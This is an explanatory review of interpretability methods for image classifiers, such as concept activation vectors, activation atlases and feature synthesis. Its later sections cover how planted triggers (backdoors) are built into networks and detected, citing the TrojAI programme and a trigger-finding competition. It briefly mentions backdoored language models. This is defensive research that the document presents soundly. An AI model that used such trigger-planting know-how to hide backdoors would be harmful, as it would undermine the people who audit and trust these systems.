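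One of the images for the hummingbird class showed a bird feeder and no hummingbird. About 15% of the training photographs in that class showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one. Neuhaus and colleagues then collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". Some of these photographs showed bees on a feeder, and the classifiers chose "hummingbird" over "bee".

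These photographs show that a feeder can produce the label in an ordinary picture, which the maximising image left open. They don't show how often this happens, because Neuhaus and colleagues used the suspected combination to find them. They also don't show that the classifiers need a feeder to recognise a hummingbird.

Neuhaus and colleagues also modified the classifier by subtracting any positive contribution that a spurious combination made to a logit. The classifier then relied less on the spurious features, and its accuracy on ordinary test photographs barely changed.

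### Testing sensitivity to a concept

For some features, such as an arm or a texture, it is hard to find or make photographs that differ only in that feature. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed changing the activations instead, with a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user collects pictures that show a concept and random pictures for comparison. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and the direction *v* at right angles to the boundary represents the concept.

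The next step measures how quickly a logit rises when the code moves slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the code for a photograph x, and *h* computes the logit from that code. The TCAV score is the share of a class's photographs for which S(x) is positive. Random pictures also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with different random pictures and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from one half.

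They applied the method to dumbbells, using 30 pictures from an image search for each concept. Arms were more important to the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tested. This result supports what Google's pictures suggested, and it doesn't depend on an image prior. But it covers only small changes to the code, and it doesn't show that a picture of a dumbbell without an arm would lose its label.

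The score also ignores the size of each feature's effect. In the three-feature example, moving the code towards more handle, more arm or more hexagonal ends always raises the dumbbell logit, so all three features score 1. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared concepts directly, by training the linear classifier to separate pictures of one concept from pictures of another. In the example, this would rank the handle above the arm. It would show no difference between the arm and the ends, because both have a weight of 1, even though only the ends help to separate dumbbell from barbell.

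Kim and colleagues also checked the method on networks whose behaviour they could establish independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, varying how often the caption was wrong, and then tested the networks on pictures without captions. Accuracy on cabs stayed high, so the networks must have relied mainly on the picture for that class. For cucumbers, accuracy depended on how reliable the captions had been. The TCAV scores closely matched both results. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time.

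Most concepts are harder to separate from the rest of a picture than captions are. Pictures of arms may also contain skin, people and gym equipment, so a direction that separates these pictures from random ones could represent any of those things instead of arms. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how serious this problem is, using 148 kinds of object and the classifier ResNet50.

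They trained a linear classifier to detect a concept such as a horse, then collected 50 photographs without horses that it wrongly labelled as containing one. They trained a second linear classifier to detect "horses" using only these mistakes as positive examples. Because none of these examples contained a horse, the second classifier could only learn what tends to accompany horses or resemble them.

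Across the 148 concepts, these deliberately wrong classifiers detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal ones and 50% for guessing. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the directions for two related objects, a sink and a toilet, had a similarity of 0.44. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the intended concept.

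Activation maximisation helped detect the problem. The maximising images for the "car" direction and the direction learned from mistakes both contained road and vegetation. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the part the two directions shared, the road and vegetation became much less prominent. Directions trained to match the outlines of objects also produced less background, with less water around boats and less grass around horses.

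A direction can be partly wrong and still be informative about the output. Moving codes towards "dog" raised the probabilities of ResNet50's dog-breed classes about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. In several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out, so someone who tested only one of those layers could have wrongly concluded that the concept of a dog doesn't affect the network's dog-breed predictions.

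### Changing the network itself

Researchers can also disable units and measure how the probability of the class changes. Shu marked the tail of a Birman cat in one photograph and ranked the channels by how much of the energy in their pictures fell on the tail. He then set channels to zero for all the Birman test photographs and recorded the average probability of the class.

| Order in which Shu removed channels | Probability with 40% removed | Probability with 70% removed |
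|---|---|---|
| Most energy on the tail first | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Least energy on the tail first | 0.94 | 0.88 |

A ranking from one photograph therefore predicted which channels mattered to the class in others. This is better evidence that the channels affect the output than the channel pictures are, but it doesn't show that the tail does, because a channel with a lot of energy on the tail may respond to long fur anywhere on the cat. Ranking the channels by a different part of the cat, or covering the tail in the photographs, would help to distinguish the effect of the tail from that of long fur in general.

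In *SALVE*, visualisation and intervention form a single procedure. Its main experiments use a ResNet-18 classifier with ten classes, including church, golf ball and petrol pump. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in the last layer before the logits, and activation maximisation and heatmaps help to identify what each direction responds to. The maximising image for one direction, for example, showed objects with the texture of a golf ball. The last step changes the classifier's weights to weaken a chosen direction:

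w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α·|c_j|)

Here w_ij is the weight of activation *j* for class *i*, c_j is the direction's contribution to that activation, and α is the strength of the edit.

Weakening the main church direction reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other classes. In a picture of a church and a golf ball, the same edit changed the label from "church" to "golf ball". So the direction affects the output. But the edit weakens whole activations, which other directions also use, so part of the effect may come from features other than the one in the visualisation.

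*SALVE* also measures how much a class relies on a direction, by finding the value of α at which the class's logit, without its constant term, falls to zero. For weak edits this is approximately

α_crit ≈ Σ_j w_ij·x_j / Σ_j |c_j|·w_ij·x_j

where x_j is activation *j* for the photograph. A low value means that most of the logit comes from activations to which the direction contributes strongly. The paper compares this threshold with the strength at which the classifier mislabels half of the photographs in the class. The two were similar for ResNet-18 but further apart for a vision transformer, where a weaker edit was enough to change the label. A label changes as soon as a rival logit is higher, which can happen long before the original logit reaches zero.

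Another direction responded to towers, which appeared in photographs of churches and of old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed accuracy on churches, probably because the classifier could still use features such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which suggests that towers counted as evidence against that class. The maximising image for the tower direction could not have revealed these differences, because the search that produces the image doesn't use the weights that connect the direction to the classes.

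## Can the methods find a feature that nobody knew was driving a class?

Someone has to suspect that the arm matters before they think to cover it in a photograph of a dumbbell. Synthetic pictures would be most useful if they could reveal features that nobody had suspected. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues used such pictures to discover objects that change a classifier's label when pasted into a photograph.

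### Unexpected associations in an activation atlas

An activation atlas is a map of pictures, each made from the average of many similar codes. Carter and colleagues passed a million ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these codes on a two-dimensional map that keeps similar codes close together, laid a grid over the map and averaged the codes in each cell. For each average *v*, they then searched for an image whose code *h* maximised

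(h · v) · cos(h, v)ⁿ

The first factor multiplies the two codes unit by unit and adds up the products. The second is their cosine similarity raised to the power *n*, which lowers the score of codes with activations that the average lacks. For example, if *v* is (1, 0), the first factor is 5 for the code (5, 5) and 4 for (4, 0). With *n* = 1, the full scores are about 3.5 and 4, so (4, 0), which points in the same direction as *v*, scores higher.

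They also estimated how much each average contributed to each class's logit by multiplying its activations by the gradient. To compare two similar classes, they placed pictures favouring one class on the left and pictures favouring the other on the right.

Some of the pictures were surprising. One that contributed more to "scuba diver" than to "snorkel" showed something round, shiny and metallic, and it also contributed strongly to "steam locomotive". The researchers suspected that the network used its locomotive detector to recognise air tanks. A picture that contributed more to "great white shark" than to "grey whale" resembled the red stitching on a baseball. Noodles contributed more to "wok" than to "frying pan".

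They then pasted such objects into photographs. A small baseball changed the label of a grey whale to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Noodles had a weaker effect on the label of a frying pan, as their position near the middle of the map suggested. In a larger test, the researchers tried ten patches for each comparison on 1000 training photographs of the original class. The patches produced the intended label in about two out of five photographs, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also pasted random noise to check that the patches weren't just hiding the original object.

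Carter and colleagues used the pictures to choose what to paste, but they had to paste a baseball into an image of a whale to show that it can make this classifier label the whale as a shark. Neither step explains why. They suggest that one detector responds both to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. That is plausible, but a red and white patch without stitching might work equally well. The result also doesn't show that the mouth must be visible for the network to recognise a real shark.

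Carter and colleagues acknowledge that not every comparison between classes reveals such patches and that they tested only one network. An atlas also can't show the feature that causes a mistake if that feature appears in none of the photographs used to make the atlas. Methods that build an image from scratch don't have this limit, but checking what they find requires a network whose mistakes have known causes.

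### A test with twelve known triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built 12 triggers into a ResNet-50 image classifier. A trigger is a feature that researchers deliberately tie to a wrong class in training, so that they know the true cause of the mistake. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a picture of a clownfish. Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects. A fork in a photograph, for example, could make the classifier label it "cicada". On test photographs, the patches produced the wrong class 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100%, and the objects only 31% to 43%.

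The researchers compared nine methods for making images that might reveal the triggers. Four were versions of activation maximisation. Each maximised either the logit of the wrong class or the activations of internal units, by adjusting either the waves that make up the image, as in *Feature Visualization*, or the weights of a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. To choose the internal units, the researchers doubled the activation of each neuron in the layer before the logits and kept the ten whose doubling raised the wrong class's logit most. They used the other five methods to look for something that would produce the wrong class when added to ordinary photographs. Two of these five used an image generator to make patches.

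For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. The two methods that used an image generator and the class-logit images made with the small network were among the most successful. Images made by searching over waves, whether for the logit or for internal units, showed no convincing success. No method recovered the styles. People who saw the images from all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

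Images of internal units were less helpful than images of the class logit, and Casper and colleagues give two likely reasons. A network usually recognises a feature such as a fork through a pattern of activity across many neurons, so there may be no single neuron whose image shows a fork. The neurons that support "cicada" also respond to many things unrelated to the trigger, and their images distract people. Some searches for images of internal units also failed completely and returned plain grey images, so the software may explain part of the low score.

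The multiple-choice format probably made some methods look more useful than they would be to someone inspecting a real classifier, who would have no list of answers to choose from. One method produced images that looked like random noise, yet people sometimes chose the right answer, perhaps because the noise happened to resemble it more than the other options.

Even so, the methods that synthesise images had a harder task than saliency maps and similar methods, which mark the important pixels in a given photograph. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of these pixel-marking methods on photographs that already contained a patch trigger. Only one method, which covers parts of the photograph in turn, consistently located the patch better than a simple edge detector.

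### Four secret triggers

A competition in 2024 used the same classifier, which also contained four triggers, all ordinary objects, that the organisers had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the guesses of five entries. The second column shows how often each trigger produced the wrong class.

| Trigger and wrong class | Success rate | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
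|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon → lawn mower | 24% | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Wooden spoon |
| Carrot → drum | 32% | Barrel | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Carrot |
| Chair → coho salmon | 18% | White dog | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Potted plant → punching bag | 40% | Boxing gloves | Christmas tree | Potted plant | Potted plant | Flowerpot |

Yun and colleagues found all four using RFLA-Gen2, as did Nicolson using TextCAVs. RFLA-Gen2 also set a new record on the original 12 triggers. It trains an image generator to make patches that produce the wrong class when pasted into photographs, while penalising patches that resemble that class.

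TextCAVs, which makes no pictures, is a version of TCAV, the method that measures how quickly a logit rises when the code moves towards a concept. Nicolson trained a simple conversion from CLIP's codes to the classifier's codes, so that a word such as "carrot" could give the concept's direction without any photographs of carrots. A language model supplied the list of words to try. TextCAVs can therefore test thousands of concepts quickly, but it can't find a concept missing from the list.

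Both entries compared the classifier with a clean one that had no triggers. Suppose that the clean classifier's lawn mower logit depends on wheels (*w*) and a handle (*h*), and that the other classifier also responds to spoons (*s*):

clean logit = 3w + 3h
logit with trigger = 3w + 3h + 2s

If the total size of the features is limited, the image that maximises the second logit contains wheels, handle and spoon in the proportions 3 : 3 : 2. A real class has many more features. With ten usual features of weight 3, the spoon would account for only about 4% of the image's squared magnitude. Subtracting the clean logit from the second logit leaves 2s, which depends only on the spoon.

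Tagade and Rumbelow, whose entry was Prototype Generation, found that maximising a logit tended to bring out a class's usual strong features and obscure subtler ones such as triggers. They therefore switched to an objective based on cosine similarity and rewarded variety among the images, but the usual features still tended to dominate. In the table, "boxing gloves" for the punching bag may be a mistake of this kind.

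Comparing with a clean classifier probably helped, but the results don't isolate its effect because the entries differed in many other ways. With TextCAVs, an expert can also remove unrelated concepts by hand instead of using a clean classifier. Casper and colleagues report no test that changes only this part of either method.

FEUD searches for a patch that produces the wrong class, describes the patch in words, and uses a diffusion model to redraw it more realistically. Its success varied from trigger to trigger, according to detailed results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on triggers. The table gives the share of people who recognised each of the original 12 triggers from FEUD's images.

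| Kind of trigger | Share of people who chose correctly |
|---|---|
| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% |
| Style | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% |
| Object | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, doughnut 76%, apple 3% |

The average for the four styles is 12.5%, exactly chance. The jaguar style was tied to the vizsla, a breed of dog, and FEUD described the trigger as a dog standing in grass. Although FEUD penalises resemblance to the wrong class, it had apparently found the usual features of the class instead of the trigger. The 3% for the apple is well below chance, so those images misled people. FEUD described that trigger as a blue and green object in someone's hands.

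### Noticing that a network is abnormal

Noticing that something is wrong with a network might be easier than identifying the feature responsible. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this by comparing pictures from 24 abnormal ResNet-50 classifiers with those from 12 normal ones. The normal classifiers differed from one another only in the random numbers used in training.

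One of the five methods they tested, called a caricature, is closely related to feature inversion. It starts from a photograph x and searches for the image x′ that maximises Φ(x′) · Φ(x), which exaggerates whatever activations the photograph caused. Denain and Steinhardt made caricatures of 50 photographs for seven layers of each classifier. They scored an abnormal classifier by

A = (average distance from its pictures to the normal ones) / (average distance between the normal ones)

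The distance measure automatically approximates how different two pictures look to people. If the normal classifiers' pictures differ from each other by 0.5 on average and the tested classifier's pictures differ from them by 0.6, the score is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. A classifier counted as detected if it scored higher than every normal classifier.

| What was unusual about the classifiers | Detected from caricatures |
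|---|---|
| A trigger | 6 of 6 |
| The number of the correct class written on some or all training photographs | 1 of 4 |
| No training photographs for one class | 0 of 3 |
| Blurred faces in the training photographs | 0 of 1 |

Caricatures also detected all ten classifiers whose training had been changed more drastically. This is less useful, because most of those classifiers were noticeably less accurate on ordinary photographs, so an accuracy test would have revealed them.

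Of these cases, the written class number is most like a naturally learned shortcut, because it appears with the right answer in training. Caricatures missed it in three of the four classifiers. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, detected it in all four, but detected the trigger in only one of the six classifiers that had one. A method's success with triggers is therefore a poor guide to its success with other kinds of feature.

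Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the pictures differed most for the photographs that contained the unusual feature. They measured how often a photograph with the feature scored higher than one without it, which would be 50% by chance. For the six classifiers with triggers, the rates were 69% to 93% for caricatures from the last of the seven layers, but mostly 45% to 65% for the other layers. For the written class numbers, only one of 28 rates exceeded 70%. So caricatures could show that a classifier with a trigger was abnormal, but they gave little indication of which photographs it mishandled.

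Denain and Steinhardt designed these tests to be easy. Real classifiers differ from one another in many harmless ways, but the normal ones in these tests were almost identical, so even a small abnormality should have stood out. Failing them is therefore stronger evidence against a method than passing them is evidence for it. The tests didn't include pictures made without a starting photograph, such as class images, which might have shown the written numbers.

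### Reconstructing triggers on a larger scale

In TrojAI, several teams competed to detect triggers in large collections of networks. One of their two main approaches was trigger inversion, which searches for a small change to the input that switches the output to a particular class. Despite its name, it is closer to activation maximisation than to feature inversion, because its target is an output rather than a code. The change must also work on ordinary inputs from other classes, so the method cannot draw the target class from scratch.

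Trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. In the four early rounds for image classifiers, the best listed results had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.93, so a randomly chosen network with a trigger received a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one more than 90% of the time. Another team's methods scored as low as 0.61 in the same rounds. These figures measure how well the methods distinguished networks with triggers from clean ones, not how closely the reconstructed triggers resembled the real ones.

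Other experiments in the programme did compare the two. Researchers searched for patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers mislabel a sign, without trying to recover the triggers. Among the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time, 73% produced the same wrong label as the planted trigger when the sign's class had one. Most of the recovered patches looked similar to the original triggers, but one had the same effect as a trigger that was an image filter. A reconstruction can therefore cause the same error as a trigger without showing the feature that the network learned.

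The secret triggers in the competition were also easier to look for because entrants knew which four classes to examine. In general, any class might have a trigger, and searching every class can be very slow. One TrojAI method cut the search time by 62% to 99% by repeatedly choosing which class to work on next, based on how quickly each class's patch was shrinking.

Reese and colleagues also describe the limits of trigger inversion. It assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and it works poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or when a trigger resembles ordinary data. Inversion is even harder for text. In a test on language models, five methods that reconstruct both a trigger and its output, including GCG, had an average AUC of 0.61, while a method that reconstructed only the output reached 0.98. The output-only method could show that a model had been altered, but not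 which words triggered the behaviour.

### From planted triggers to learned shortcuts

A planted trigger is usually a single, known feature with a strong effect, whereas a shortcut that a network learns by itself may be weak, mixed with other features and hard to name. Casper and colleagues therefore warn that finding triggers may be much easier than finding real faults. They also note that 12 triggers and a multiple-choice survey are a narrow basis for judging a method.

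A trigger's strength is probably not the only thing that affects whether it is found. All five competition entries found the spoon and four found the chair, the two weakest of the secret triggers, while only three found the potted plant, the strongest. Four triggers are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a feature can be found even if it produces the wrong label less than a fifth of the time.

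TrojAI gives mixed evidence about weaker triggers. On models that answer questions about a text, detectors developed for strong triggers did almost as well on weak ones, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. But on a small set of language models, four detectors that had been perfect on strong triggers became less accurate by widely varying amounts, and the worst did little better than guessing.

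Comparison with a clean network may not work for learned shortcuts. Neuhaus and colleagues found that four ImageNet classifiers labelled bird feeders "hummingbird". If two classifiers have both learned that association from the same photographs, subtracting one's hummingbird logit from the other's removes the feeder along with the bird. The comparison works for a spoon and a lawn mower because the clean classifier never learned to connect them. Finding a natural shortcut this way would require a network that hasn't learned it, and making one usually requires knowing what the shortcut is.

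Someone searching for sabotage would count a learned shortcut as a false alarm. In most TrojAI rounds, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean networks. The researchers suspected that these networks had weaknesses of their own, such as associating cows with grass, but did not establish this. Small patches could also fool clean traffic-sign classifiers, but none worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

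One TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, filters out such cases. It treats a reconstructed trigger as natural if the features the trigger adds largely match those that already distinguish the two classes. This filtering made several detectors more accurate. Someone looking for learned shortcuts would want to keep many of the results that Ex-Ray discards.

SNAFUE found only one of the four secret triggers, but it has done better at finding associations that nobody planted. It uses an image generator to make patches that push a classifier towards a chosen class. It then searches about 265,000 real pictures for those with the most similar codes, pastes the best 300 into photographs and keeps the ten that work best. Casper and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 classifier without planted triggers, starting with nine examples of such pasting from earlier studies, three of them from the activation atlas. SNAFUE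 found effective pictures for all nine, and in most cases they showed features similar to those in the original studies. The associations in the atlas may therefore extend beyond InceptionV1.

They then ran SNAFUE on every ImageNet class, paired with each of the five classes the network most often confused with it. For about a fifth of these 5000 pairs, the best picture changed the label in at least half of the test photographs. Pictures of cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and pictures of young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles, probably because children often appear on tricycles in the training photographs. It was much harder to make the network confuse unrelated classes. Of 1000 pictures meant to make it label clothes as vehicles, street signs or traffic lights, only one worked in at least half of the photographs.

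Pasting verifies that a whole picture has an effect, but someone still has to work out which part of it matters. When researchers used SNAFUE to search for pictures that would change the label from redbone to vizsla, both breeds of dog, brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass each appeared in several of the results. The researchers could not tell by looking at the pictures which of these features had changed the label.
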